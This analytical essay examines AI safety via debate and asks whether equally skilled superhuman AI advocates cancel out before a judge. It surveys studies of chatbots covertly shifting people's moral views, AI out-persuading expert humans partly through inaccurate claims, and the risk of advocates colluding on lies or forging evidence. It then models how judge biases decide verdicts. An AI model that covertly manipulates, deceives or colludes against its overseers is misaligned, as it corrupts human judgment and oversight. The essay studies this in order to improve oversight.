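# Do equally superhuman opposing advocates cancel out, or do the judge's biases decide?

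## What would it mean for two superhuman advocates to cancel out?

AI safety researchers have proposed debate as a way to get reliable answers from AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who supervise them. Two AI systems, the *advocates*, argue for opposite answers to a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. Only the advocate whose answer the judge picks earns a reward. An advocate's *persuasive skill* is its ability to move the judge, by good reasons or other means, and *manipulation* is moving the judge by something other than the merits of the case. Courts and parliaments rely on similar contests between people, whose skill is rarely equal and never far beyond the audience's own. If both advocates are equally skilled and far more persuasive than any human, the effects of their rhetoric might cancel out and leave the reasons to decide the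 verdict, or something else might decide it, such as the judge's own weaknesses.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method to address a limit on human feedback. Developers can train a system by rating its work only as long as the raters can tell good work from bad, and some answers contain flaws too subtle for a person to find. Another system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might be mistaken, so the first system needs a chance to reply. The exchange continues until it reaches a statement simple enough for a person to check.

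In the game, both advocates see a question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge picks a winner. The judge might be told, for example, to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one advocate's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both advocates when both seem honest, but decided against it because nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance and the two could collude on a consistent set of lies.

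Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of the merits of both places. But each advocate picks the objection it expects will most weaken the other side's case, so a single line of argument between strong opponents is evidence about all the lines they left out. Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. If the advocates play perfectly, a judge capable only of quick calculations can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge in that proof is limited but never makes a mistake.

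With human judges, the proposal rests on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper's one experiment on this claim used images of handwritten digits. Two advocates saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a simple image-recognition program. Given six random pixels, the program named the correct digit 59.4% of the time. When the advocates chose the six pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit beforehand, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. That is a real gain, but the advocates could not reveal a false pixel or flatter the program, so the experiment did not test how rhetoric affects a person. Later experiments have used language models arguing in text.

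Irving and colleagues designed their debate game for equally skilled advocates. They warn that an advocate much stronger than its opponent may tell lies that the opponent cannot refute, so they propose using the same model on both sides. Their game also lets each advocate choose its answer, so both may defend the same one. The question here concerns the harder case, in which the advocates must defend opposite sides, as in the digit experiment.

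### One moral adviser, or two

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a short announcement of the method for general readers, compares the advocates to expert witnesses before a jury. It also lists value questions on which human judges are biased as a test still to come. Those questions matter to anyone who wants to use AI to think about ethics, because a single superhuman adviser can steer a person without their knowing it.

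Weak versions of this already happen. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of acts such as a manager's promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and others with a neutral chatbot. On a nine-point scale, the ratings the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. The ratings it tried to raise rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the neutral cases barely changed. Participants found both chatbots equally likable and convincing, from which Teng and colleagues infer that they had not noticed the push. The sample is small, and only 26 people contributed to the upward result. The chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, where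 extreme first ratings tend to drift on their own, but Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation.

An adviser can have this influence without a settled view of its own. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that ChatGPT, two weeks after its release in 2022, argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one life to save five when researchers asked it essentially the same question in fresh conversations. Either answer could affect a user's own judgment.

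One might reply that moral reflection is supposed to let good advice change our minds. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) distinguish being convinced by an adviser's reasons, which may increase a person's understanding, from simply deferring to the adviser, which may reduce it. Their participants trusted human advisers more than AI ones but found the two equally persuasive on everyday moral dilemmas. It can be hard for people to tell whether they have been convinced or have merely deferred. The obvious remedy is an equally skilled adviser on the other side, who can supply the reasons the first one left out.

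### How persuasive AI already is

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people, and publicly registered their plans before collecting data. In three of the experiments, each participant rated a British policy stance from 0 to 100, talked for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and participants did not know which. The researchers measured every effect against conversations in which an AI chatted about a neutral topic.

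| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament among 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitors in international debating, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same competitors after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

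The debating competitors chose the issues by vote, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues coached them by letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. No individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

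Much of the AI's lead came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debating competitors wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached competitors. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation correlated closely with its persuasive effect, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner got wrong. So the persuasive skill measured in these experiments was at least partly separate from accuracy. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, an AI effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

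Nobody in these experiments heard both sides from AI. Each conversation had one partner arguing a preset stance, and people who returned for further sessions in the same experiment discussed other issues. Debate researchers call this arrangement, in which a single advocate argues one side to the judge, *consultancy*. The voter studies in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) also used it. In those studies, chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points toward Kamala Harris, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points. A one-sided push of about 13 points is evidence that an unopposed advocate is dangerous. Two opposing pushes of that size might cancel out, or the later one might prevail, but we can't tell which from these data.

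Some writers doubt that the laboratory results carry over to ordinary life. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, places current AI between the median person and the median professional once persuasion includes building relationships and holding attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that only 1.7% of the voters one American campaign targeted with chatbots in 2026 replied, and argues that experiments make persuasion easy because their subjects have already agreed to listen. This is a serious objection to forecasts about elections, but it has much less force against debate, because the judge has also agreed to listen.

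Two advocates with equal abilities may also differ in how hard they argue their sides, even if they are copies of one model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the best systems could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even when both sides can use those systems.

### Three meanings of "cancel out"

Suppose two equally superhuman advocates debate whether everyone alive should give up a tenth of their income so that a much larger number of people can live well in later centuries. One argues for the sacrifice and the other against it. Before they begin, the judge's confidence in the case for sacrifice is 30 out of 100, which is her *prior leaning*. She will rule in favor only if her confidence ends above 50. We also assume, purely for illustration, that the better reasons support the sacrifice.

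"They cancel out" may mean that the judge ends where she began. The advocates pull equally hard in opposite directions, so she finishes at 30 and rules against the sacrifice. Someone whose main fear is manipulation could be content with that, since listening has not harmed her. But it has not helped her either, because she heard the better reasons and still ruled against them.

Cancelling out may instead mean that she follows the better reasons. The manipulation on one side offsets the manipulation on the other, the arguments remain, and she finishes at 80. Her view has moved by 50 points, so a researcher who measured only movement would conclude that the advocates had influenced her strongly and that nothing had cancelled.

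People also say that advocates "cancel out" when each side wins half the time. Imagine a hundred hearings of the same case, each before the same judge with no memory of the others, which end in fifty verdicts for the sacrifice and fifty against. This variation between hearings of an identical case is called *noise*. When one side has the better case, an even split is what flipping a coin would produce, so it is a poor test of whether the advocates cancel out, even though wins are easy to count.

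Win counts can also mislead, because wins can be counted by advocate or by answer. Suppose two copies of one model debate a thousand different questions, with sides assigned at random. Even if the judge picks the better-supported answer every time, each copy wins about half its debates, because each gets the stronger case about half the time. An even record between the advocates is therefore a sign that they are equally skilled, but it doesn't show how the judge reached her verdicts. If the same question is debated many times and each answer wins about half the time, that is a sign that the merits are equal or that they aren't deciding the outcome.

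All three readings agree when the judge starts at 50 and the reasons on each side are equally good. If either condition changes, the readings disagree. A judge who returns to 30 every time gives one side a hundred wins out of a hundred, and a judge who moves to 80 every time gives the other side all hundred. Only the reading about reasons is useful to someone who hopes to learn from a debate, and the word *cancelling* is best kept for that reading, in which equal persuasive skill has no net effect on the verdict, so the merits decide.

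### Two rival answers

One answer is that equal advocates cancel out because their rhetorical skills offset each other. Each can appeal to fear or vanity as effectively as the other, and each has the skill to expose the other's tricks. They differ only in the case they have to argue, so the verdict goes to the side with the better facts and stronger arguments. Irving and colleagues hope for something close to this, expecting that once neither advocate can gain by changing its strategy, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

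The rival answer is that when the advocates' rhetoric balances, whatever remains unbalanced decides the verdict, and the merits are only one candidate. The judge's prior leaning could decide it, as could a *bias*, a stable tendency to favor one side for a reason unrelated to the merits. So could who speaks last, or chance, since the same judge might have ruled the other way on another day. Irving and colleagues raised part of this worry themselves when they asked whether any argument could dislodge a false statement that the judge already believes. In the case of the sacrifice, a judge who can picture her neighbors losing a tenth of their income, but cannot picture anyone in the year 2500, might rule against it however well both advocates argued.

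## Why might equal advocates leave only the reasons to decide?

If two chess players are equally strong and one of them starts with an extra rook, the player with the rook should win. Skill can't explain the result, because neither player has more of it. People who expect equal advocates to cancel out think that being right is like having the extra rook. Their argument has four premises:

1. The advocates have equal persuasive skill. Either one can use any technique that the other can use, and just as well.
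2. Their rewards are opposed, so neither gains by helping the other mislead the judge.
3. Each advocate gains by exposing the other. If one of them lies to the judge or flatters her, the other can say so and win the debate.
4. The better-supported side has more true material to use. Its advocate can rely on evidence and arguments that survive criticism, while the opponent soon has to stretch or invent.

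Proponents conclude that the judge will pick the better-supported answer. Both advocates have equal skill, opposed rewards and the chance to expose each other, so these conditions favor neither side. Only a difference in the true material available to each advocate can favor one of them, and only if the judge responds to it. For example, having twice as many good arguments doesn't help an advocate if the judge decides by tone of voice.

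### Methods that work better for the true side

Scott Alexander's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) sorts methods of winning people over by whether they favor those who are right. A *symmetric* weapon works equally well for anyone. Violence is symmetric because a bad person's punches land as hard as a good person's. Rhetoric is symmetric too, since emotional appeals worked for both Martin Luther King and Hitler. A health agency can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. An *asymmetric* weapon works better for the side that is right. Alexander's example is logical debate, which, when done properly, can only prove true things.

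Alexander says that with only symmetric weapons, "the best you can hope for is to win by coincidence," such as by having the better speaker in a given year, which should give each side about half the victories. Two equally skilled advocates remove that luck. If every method they use is symmetric, their efforts balance exactly and the judge learns nothing about the question from the debate. Equal advocates can therefore leave the reasons to decide only if at least one of their methods is asymmetric. That method need not be powerful. If the rhetoric on both sides offsets, even a modest advantage in evidence could settle the verdict.

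Whether exposing an opponent is an asymmetric method, one that helps the honest advocate more than the liar, depends on what the judge can check. Suppose one advocate cites a study that doesn't exist, and the other points this out. The liar can reply that its opponent's genuine study is the fake one. A judge who can look up both studies will believe the true accusation, but if the judge can't, the two accusations sound alike and exposure helps both advocates equally. How often advocates expose each other in practice is a question for experiments.

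True evidence can help the side that is wrong. Alexander mentions that tobacco companies sponsored accurate research into causes of disease other than smoking, so that people would pay attention to those causes instead.

Alexander himself claims only that logical debate favors the right side under ideal conditions, which may never occur in real life. He says it works only on people who listen in good faith and can follow the issues. He also thinks a productive debate needs two people who respect each other, are prepared to find out that they are wrong, and have no audience keeping score. A debate between AI advocates fails most of these conditions by design, since each advocate is there only to win.

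That would be a serious problem if the advocates had to learn from each other. But here the judge has to learn, and she may be able to learn from two advocates who have no interest in the truth. Economists have studied this possibility since the 1980s.

### When each side reveals its own facts

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) asks when a decision maker can depend on people who are trying to influence her. In its model, the parties can withhold facts but can't fake them, because the decision maker can verify whatever she hears. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) illustrates this assumption with a seller who can prove that a product meets one standard without mentioning a stricter one that it fails.

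For example, a judge might have to decide whether a dam is unsafe. Six equally important facts are relevant, and she can check any of them once somebody mentions it. Four suggest that the dam is unsafe: water is seeping through its base, the foundation has shifted, samples of the concrete failed a strength test, and one of the gates is stuck. Two suggest that it is safe: it survived a severe flood last year, and a recent inspection found no new cracks. The judge believes whatever she can verify, and it never occurs to her that people may have left something out.

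If the judge hears only the advocate arguing that the dam is safe, she learns two facts, both reassuring, and makes the wrong decision. If she hears both advocates, the one arguing that the dam is unsafe will mention all four facts that support its case, since leaving any out could only hurt its chances. The other will mention its two for the same reason. The judge learns all six facts, even though neither advocate volunteers one that helps its opponent, and rules that the dam is unsafe. She would have ruled the same way after reading the complete engineering file. Economists call this the *full-information decision*.

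A shrewder judge might not need the second advocate. If she knows that there are six facts and the advocate for safety names only two, she can infer that the other four are bad news. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed. When she isn't, they find that competition between the parties is not enough in general, but can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed. If the dam's owner employed both advocates, for example, the four worrying facts might never come out.

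A debate between two answers with one winner meets this condition by design, because any fact that bears on the choice between the answers helps one of the advocates. This is probably the best support economics gives for using debate to supervise superhuman systems. The judge doesn't have to be cleverer than the advocates or understand their motives. But a fact that supports a third answer, for example that the real danger is a weak levee further downstream, helps neither advocate, so neither has a reason to bring it up.

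The judge must also weigh the facts sensibly. Suppose the advocate for safety adds five true but trivial facts, such as that the railings are new and the paint is fresh. A judge who only counts facts will now rule that the dam is safe, by seven to four. The tobacco companies did something similar with their research. People seem vulnerable to this tactic, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI and human persuaders had more effect when they made more checkable claims.

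### When advocates choose what to find out

The parties Milgrom and Roberts study already know the facts. An advocate may also be able to choose which facts anyone finds out, and it can mislead the judge by choosing a slanted test. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) study parties who choose what information to gather.

Suppose our judge starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a dam is unsafe, and will have it drained if the chance rises above 50%. The advocate for draining commissions a test that always reports danger when a dam is unsafe, but also reports danger at 40% of safe dams. Out of a hundred such dams, 30 are unsafe and 70 are safe, so the test reports danger at 30 + 28 = 58 of them. The judge knows exactly how slanted the test is, so when she sees a report of danger, she correctly calculates that the chance the dam is unsafe is 30/58, or about 52%,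 and has it drained. She drains 58 of the hundred dams, although only 30 are unsafe.

Now suppose the advocate for safety can also commission tests. It is losing all 58 of those cases, so testing those dams again can't hurt it. An accurate test would clear the 28 safe ones. The advocate might prefer a test slanted in its favor, which would also clear some unsafe dams, but then the advocate for draining would gain by retesting the cleared dams. As long as the judge is uncertain about a dam, whichever advocate is about to lose has a reason to reveal more. The process stops when she knows which 30 dams are unsafe.

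Gentzkow and Kamenica show that parties with fully opposed interests will reveal everything if their payoffs meet a certain condition. The dam example suggests why some condition is necessary. An advocate reveals more only when it might benefit from a better-informed judge, as it could there because the verdict flips at 50%. Suppose each advocate were instead rewarded in proportion to the judge's final confidence in its side. Honest evidence can raise or lower her confidence, but the expected change is zero. Neither advocate could expect to gain from a test, so neither would have a reason to commission one. Debate designers should therefore be careful about replacing a verdict with a confidence score.

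The advocate for safety also needed the freedom to retest exactly the dams that its opponent's test had condemned. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, assume this freedom by letting each party choose any test, including one whose results depend on the other's. Each party sees its own results privately and can then send only verifiable messages about them, but greater competition still tends to bring out more information.

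In a laboratory version of this game, described in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021), two competing senders together revealed more than a single sender did, and the receiver earned more. But they didn't reveal everything, as the theory says they should. The researchers explain the shortfall with a model in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but still make mistakes. Superhuman advocates should make fewer mistakes. The judge, however, would still have to work out that a report of danger from a slanted test means only a 52% chance of danger, which is harder than anything Milgrom and Roberts's naive judge had to do.

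### When the judge is biased

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, model an idealized lawsuit decided by a jury with two faults. The jury treats the evidence it hears as a random sample, although each side has selected whatever helps its own case, and it starts out leaning toward one side. They found that the jury still reaches the full-information decision as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

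Botelho describes their model as a coin-flipping game. The coin lands heads a fixed share of the time, say 60%, which represents the strength of the plaintiff's case. Both sides know this share, and the jury has to estimate it. Each side can flip the coin as often as it likes at a constant cost per flip. The plaintiff shows the jury only heads, and the defendant shows it only tails. The jury's bias works like flips it had already seen before the trial. For example, a jury that favors the defendant might start with three heads and nine tails. It adds the flips it sees in court, and its estimate is the overall share of heads.

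The side with the stronger case needs less effort to find favorable evidence. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the plaintiff needs about 1.7 flips on average to get a head, while the defendant needs 2.5 to get a tail. Flipping coins is therefore an asymmetric weapon in Alexander's sense. The jury's initial leaning also affects how much each side gains from more evidence. If the jury starts out leaning toward the defendant, as if it had already seen many tails, one more head moves its estimate further than it otherwise would and one more tail moves it less, so the plaintiff works harder and the defendant eases off.

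A little algebra shows that these adjustments remove the leaning completely. Suppose the jury starts with *a* heads and *b* tails, and sees *H* heads and *T* tails in court, making *N* in all. Its estimate is (*a* + *H*)/*N*. Let *V* be what it is worth to either side to move the estimate all the way from 0 to 100%, *c* the cost of a flip, and *p* the true share of heads. One more head is worth *V*(*b* + *T*)/*N*² to the plaintiff and costs *c*/*p*. One more tail is worth *V*(*a* + *H*)/*N*² to the defendant and costs *c*/(1 − *p*). Each side stops when the next result is worth just what it costs. Dividing one condition by the other gives

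(*a* + *H*)/(*b* + *T*) = *p*/(1 − *p*),

which means that the jury's estimate equals *p*, whatever *a* and *b* were.

The table gives the calculation for a coin with 60% heads and a *V* worth 125 flips. The result fails for the juries in the last two rows.

| The jury | Heads shown | Tails shown | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts as if it had seen 6 heads and 6 tails | 12 | 6 | 60% |
| Starts as if it had seen 3 heads and 9 tails | 15 | 3 | 60% |
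| Starts as if it had seen 3 heads and 20 tails | 16 | 0 | 49% |
| Starts with nothing, but counts every tail twice | 18 | 12 | 43% |

Even where the jury's leaning disappears from the estimate, the side it disfavors has to produce more evidence. Before an even-handed jury, the plaintiff flips about 20 coins to get 12 heads. Before a jury that leans moderately toward the defendant, the plaintiff has to flip about 25 to bring the jury to the same estimate, while the defendant flips only half as many as before. If the jury leans far enough, the defendant does best by showing nothing, and the plaintiff stops before fully offsetting the leaning because further heads would cost more than they are worth.

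Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, agree that the bias vanishes when both sides produce evidence, but they raise two objections. The first is that people can decide not to sue, or not to fight a suit, and they find that a strong jury bias lowers the quality of the cases that plaintiffs file and defendants contest. This objection does not apply to a debate in which the advocates must argue opposite sides. It does apply if advocates may choose their answers, as the 2018 proposal allows, because an advocate could then avoid the work of changing the judge's mind by defending what she already believes.

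Farmer and Pecorino's other objection is harder to answer. They find that a different form of jury bias generally does affect the outcome. Botelho explains that this bias is multiplicative, whereas Froeb and Kobayashi's is additive. The simplest version is a jury that counts every tail twice, as in the last row of the table. The two sides show 18 heads and 12 tails, which is the right proportion, but the jury counts 18 heads and 24 tails. Double counting changes the value of an extra head and an extra tail by the same factor, so it gives the plaintiff no special incentive to work harder and correct the error. A strong enough case would still win. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, the same jury would estimate about 82% heads.

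A judge's prior leaning may do little harm if it acts like evidence she imagines having seen, because the advocates have a reason to show her enough real evidence to outweigh it. A bias in how she weighs what she hears does more harm, and equally skilled advocates don't correct it.

Botelho also questions whether a naive jury is the right one to study. In her model, the court chooses whether to rely on both parties, one of them, its own expert or nobody, and the parties can report evidence against themselves. The court's prior beliefs then affect the result again, so a judge who tries to outguess the advocates may lose the protection that Froeb and Kobayashi's simpler jury had. The parties present their evidence simultaneously, so the model doesn't show whether speaking last would be an advantage.

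### The assumptions, and where they fail

These results hold only if the judge can check facts, nobody invents them, and she takes in everything she hears. Superhuman advocates make all three conditions harder to meet.

A superhuman advocate may rely on facts that no person could verify in a lifetime. The 2018 proposal's remedy is to narrow the dispute to one checkable statement. This should work for a question that breaks down neatly into parts, but it helps less when the advocates agree on the facts and disagree about what they mean. For example, everyone may accept that water is seeping through the base of a dam, while one advocate calls this normal for a dam of its age and the other calls it the beginning of a collapse.

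*Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court that must choose between rival interpretations of the same evidence and can't perfectly tell which is more likely. An extreme interpretation is less likely to win but gains its advocate more if it does. In the model, the court's decisions end up biased in favor of the party whose interpretation is less likely and more extreme, and this bias disappears as the court gets better at telling the interpretations apart or as the evidence grows. In a debate with two fixed answers, an extreme interpretation gains nothing extra, so advocates should be less tempted to offer one. The temptation would return if they were arguing over an amount, such as how much of their income people should give up.

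Invented evidence does more damage. Froeb and Kobayashi's result depends on the plaintiff being unable to pass off a tail as a head. If both sides could forge flips, and a forged head cost the same as a forged tail, the same algebra would give an estimate of 50% whatever the coin's true odds, because the side that was right could no longer produce evidence more cheaply. Language models can already write plausible false claims at almost no cost, so the advocates would have to expose each other's false claims for the result to hold.

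Forgery can also distort a case when it is expensive. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) models two parties who can misrepresent evidence to an arbiter at a cost. The two parties never both testify. One testifies if the evidence strongly favors its side. If the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected, neither testifies, and the arbiter decides from prior beliefs alone.

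When the judge is assumed to take in everything, the results are mixed, but cheaper flips do improve accuracy in the coin game. The jury that started as if it had seen 3 heads and 20 tails ended at 49%. If flips cost half as much, the plaintiff shows it 33 heads, the defendant shows it 4 tails, and it ends at the correct 60%. This is a good reason to expect that superhuman advocates should be able to overcome stronger leanings, since they can find evidence far more cheaply than lawyers can.

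But this holds only while the jury can take in all the evidence. Suppose it can absorb just ten results from each side, and flipping is so easy that each side can always find ten in its favor. The jury then sees ten heads and ten tails whatever the coin. If its prior leaning amounted to three heads and nine tails, that leaning would decide the case, because the jury would put the chance of heads at 13/32, or about 41%, even for a coin that landed heads 90% of the time.

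The better-supported side may have an advantage because real evidence varies in strength. If each side can show only ten items, it will pick its best ten, and the better-supported side's ten may be visibly stronger. The 2018 proposal rests on a similar hope about the advocates' choice of objections. The judge must still be able to recognize the stronger item.

Moral disputes strain the assumptions in other ways. In the dispute over whether everyone should give up a tenth of their income for people in later centuries, the judge can check what that would cost a typical family, and perhaps whether past investments of this kind did any good. She can't look up whether people who don't exist yet have a claim on those who do. She can still check whether her own views are consistent. An advocate can show that her views about the distant future contradict her views about her own grandchildren, but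 only if they really do. She would then know that she must change one of the two views, but not which one.

Inventing cases is also a normal part of ethics. An advocate who makes up an inspection in a dispute about a dam is cheating, but an advocate in a moral dispute can make up a case and ask what the judge thinks of it. Two superhuman advocates could each produce as many vivid cases as the judge would consider. In the coin game, the better side has an advantage because its evidence is easier to find, but it isn't clear that the better side of a moral question has any such advantage in made-up cases. If the judge's reactions to these cases are reliable, it seems that a correct moral view should handle them better than an incorrect one, but a superhuman advocate would choose cases where the judge's reactions are unreliable.

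Alexander later considered the possibility that reason sometimes favors the wrong side, in a follow-up essay read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast as *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019). Morality is a likely place for this to happen. A custom might protect people in ways its followers can't explain, and in a debate about abolishing it, the advocate for abolition would have most of the good arguments.

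Even if every assumption held, these results would guarantee only the full-information decision, the one the judge would make if she knew everything relevant. For the dam, that is very likely the correct decision, because once she knows about the seepage, the foundation and the concrete, little is left to disagree about. For the sacrifice, two judges could learn every fact, hear every argument and still rule differently, because one cares more about strangers in the year 2500 than the other does.

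## What is left to decide the verdict when skill is equal?

In the economists' models, a jury may lean toward one side or weigh evidence badly, but nobody flatters or frightens it. Superhuman advocates could do both. A simple model can include this manipulation along with the merits and the judge's prior leaning. Its numbers are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured these quantities for a real judge.

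### A simple model

The model uses *log-odds*, which allow separate influences on a verdict to be added together. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 75% chance has odds of 3 and log-odds of about 1.1, while a 50% chance has log-odds of 0 and a 25% chance has log-odds of about −1.1. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a 50% chance to 62% but a 90% chance to only 94%, so the same addition changes the probability most when the outcome is in doubt.

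Suppose advocate A argues that everyone should give up a tenth of their income for people in later centuries, and advocate B argues against it. In the model,

log-odds of a verdict for A = *R* + *s*(*vA* − *vB*) + *b* + noise.

*R* stands for the merits, meaning how far the reasons on both sides, taken together, would move this judge toward A if neither advocate manipulated her. *s* is the persuasive skill that both advocates share. *vA* and *vB* are how open she is to manipulation toward A's side and toward B's. Each advocate's manipulation pushes her toward that advocate's side by *s* times her openness in that direction. *b* is her prior leaning, positive if she started out favoring A. Because noise makes verdicts vary between hearings, the other terms determine only A's chances of winning.

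Suppose the merits modestly favor A (*R* = 0.5) and the judge starts with no leaning (*b* = 0). If she is equally open to manipulation in both directions, the two advocates' pushes cancel exactly in this version of the model, leaving only the merits. A wins about 62% of the time, whether the advocates are clumsy or superhuman.

### Equal skill is not equal effect

Suppose the judge is slightly easier to manipulate against the sacrifice, perhaps because its costs are easier to picture than its benefits. Let *vA* = 1.0 and *vB* = 1.2. When both advocates have a skill of 1, B's push is 0.2 larger than A's, and A wins about 57% of the time. At a skill of 5, the difference is 1.0, which outweighs the merits, and A wins about 38% of the time. At a skill of 10, A wins about 18% of the time.

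The advocates are equally skilled in all three cases, as the argument for cancelling requires. But the same technique can move this judge further in one direction than in the other, and greater skill multiplies the difference. The merits no longer decide the verdict once *s* reaches 2.5, where the difference between the pushes equals *R*.

The judge's weaknesses could also happen to favor the better side. If *vA* were 1.2 and *vB* 1.0, A would win 67% of the time at a skill of 1 and 92% at a skill of 10. If a judge's weaknesses favor the better side on half of the questions she hears and the worse side on the other half, she rules for the better side 62% of the time at a skill of 1, 55% at a skill of 10 and 51% at a skill of 20. Meanwhile her verdict on each question becomes more predictable, so a researcher who had her rehear the same cases would find her more consistent even as her accuracy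 fell toward 50%.

To cancel out, the advocates' skills must also match more closely as they increase. If the judge is equally open to both sides but A has 5% less skill than B, A's chances are barely different from what they would be with equal skill when B's skill is 1, but they fall from 62% to 50% when B's skill is 10.

A prior leaning behaves differently because skill doesn't multiply it. If the judge starts at 30%, *b* is about −0.85, and with balanced manipulation A wins about 41% of the time at every level of skill. In this model, strong advocates neither worsen nor remove an ordinary prior leaning.

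### What could keep the merits ahead

The basic model holds the merits fixed while manipulation grows, which may be unfair to skilled advocates, who also find better reasons and explain them more clearly. Suppose *R* grows in proportion to skill, from 0.5 at a skill of 1 to 5 at a skill of 10. Then A's chances rise to 95%, even with the judge who is easier to manipulate toward B. The merits outweigh the judge's bias if each extra unit of skill adds more to the reasons than to the difference between the pushes. Here it adds 0.5 to the reasons and 0.2 to the difference.

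But the number of good reasons on any question is limited, and so is the number a judge can follow. If *R* instead grows with the square root of skill, the merits lead only until *s* reaches 6.25. In that case, better reasons only delay the problem unless something also limits the manipulation.

Rebuttal might preserve the merits' lead. If each advocate can expose enough of the other's tricks to remove 80% of each push, A wins 52% of the time at a skill of 10, instead of 18%. But removing a fixed share only delays the problem, since the merits lose their lead at a skill of 12.5. For the merits to win at every level of skill, the share of each push that survives must shrink at least as fast as skill grows. If a tenth survives at a skill of 10 and a twentieth at a skill of 20, the difference between the pushes stays at 0.2 and A keeps winning 57% of the time.

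Rebuttal may also work better against one side. If B's push is 20% stronger than A's, and A's rebuttals remove 60% of B's push while B's remove 50% of A's, the remaining pushes are almost equal and the merits decide the verdict. If those percentages are reversed, the difference between the pushes is the same as it was without rebuttal, even though each push has shrunk by at least half. Only experiments can show which side rebuttal helps.

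Persuasion may also have a ceiling. Perhaps fear can move this judge only so far, however skilled the advocate. Suppose no push can exceed 6. At a skill of 5, A's push is 5 and B's is 6, so A wins 38% of the time, as before. At a skill of 10, both advocates hit the ceiling, their pushes cancel, and A again wins 62% of the time. In this version, superhuman advocates are safer than moderately skilled ones. But the judge could have a different ceiling for each side. If pushes toward B can reach 7.2, B's lead stops growing at 1.2, and A wins 33% of the time. When both advocates are very strong, A's better case makes A the likely winner only if *R* is greater than the difference between B's ceiling and A's.

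The table gives A's chances in each version, with no prior leaning. Every row after the first uses the judge who is slightly easier to manipulate toward B.

| Version of the model | Skill 1 | Skill 5 | Skill 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge equally open to both sides | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Judge slightly more open toward B | 57% | 38% | 18% |
| Reasons grow in proportion to skill | 57% | 82% | 95% |
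| Reasons grow with the square root of skill | 57% | 53% | 40% |
| Rebuttal removes 80% of each push | 61% | 57% | 52% |
| No push can exceed 6 | 57% | 38% | 62% |
| Pushes can reach 6 toward A and 7.2 toward B | 57% | 38% | 33% |

### How researchers rate persuasive skill

Researchers who run debates between AI models measure persuasive skill with a formula of the same family, the formula for the *Elo ratings* used in chess. The chance that A beats B is 1/(1 + 10^((*EB* − *EA*)/400)), where *EA* and *EB* are their ratings. This is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of a win equal the difference between the players' strengths. A lead of 87 Elo points equals about 0.5 in log-odds, the same as the merits in the illustration.

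Equal ratings, like an even record of wins, don't show how the judge reached her verdicts. The rating formula has no term for the merits of the case or the judge's leaning or weaknesses, and these influences average out because researchers usually have each advocate argue both sides. Two equally rated advocates could therefore fit any row of the table.

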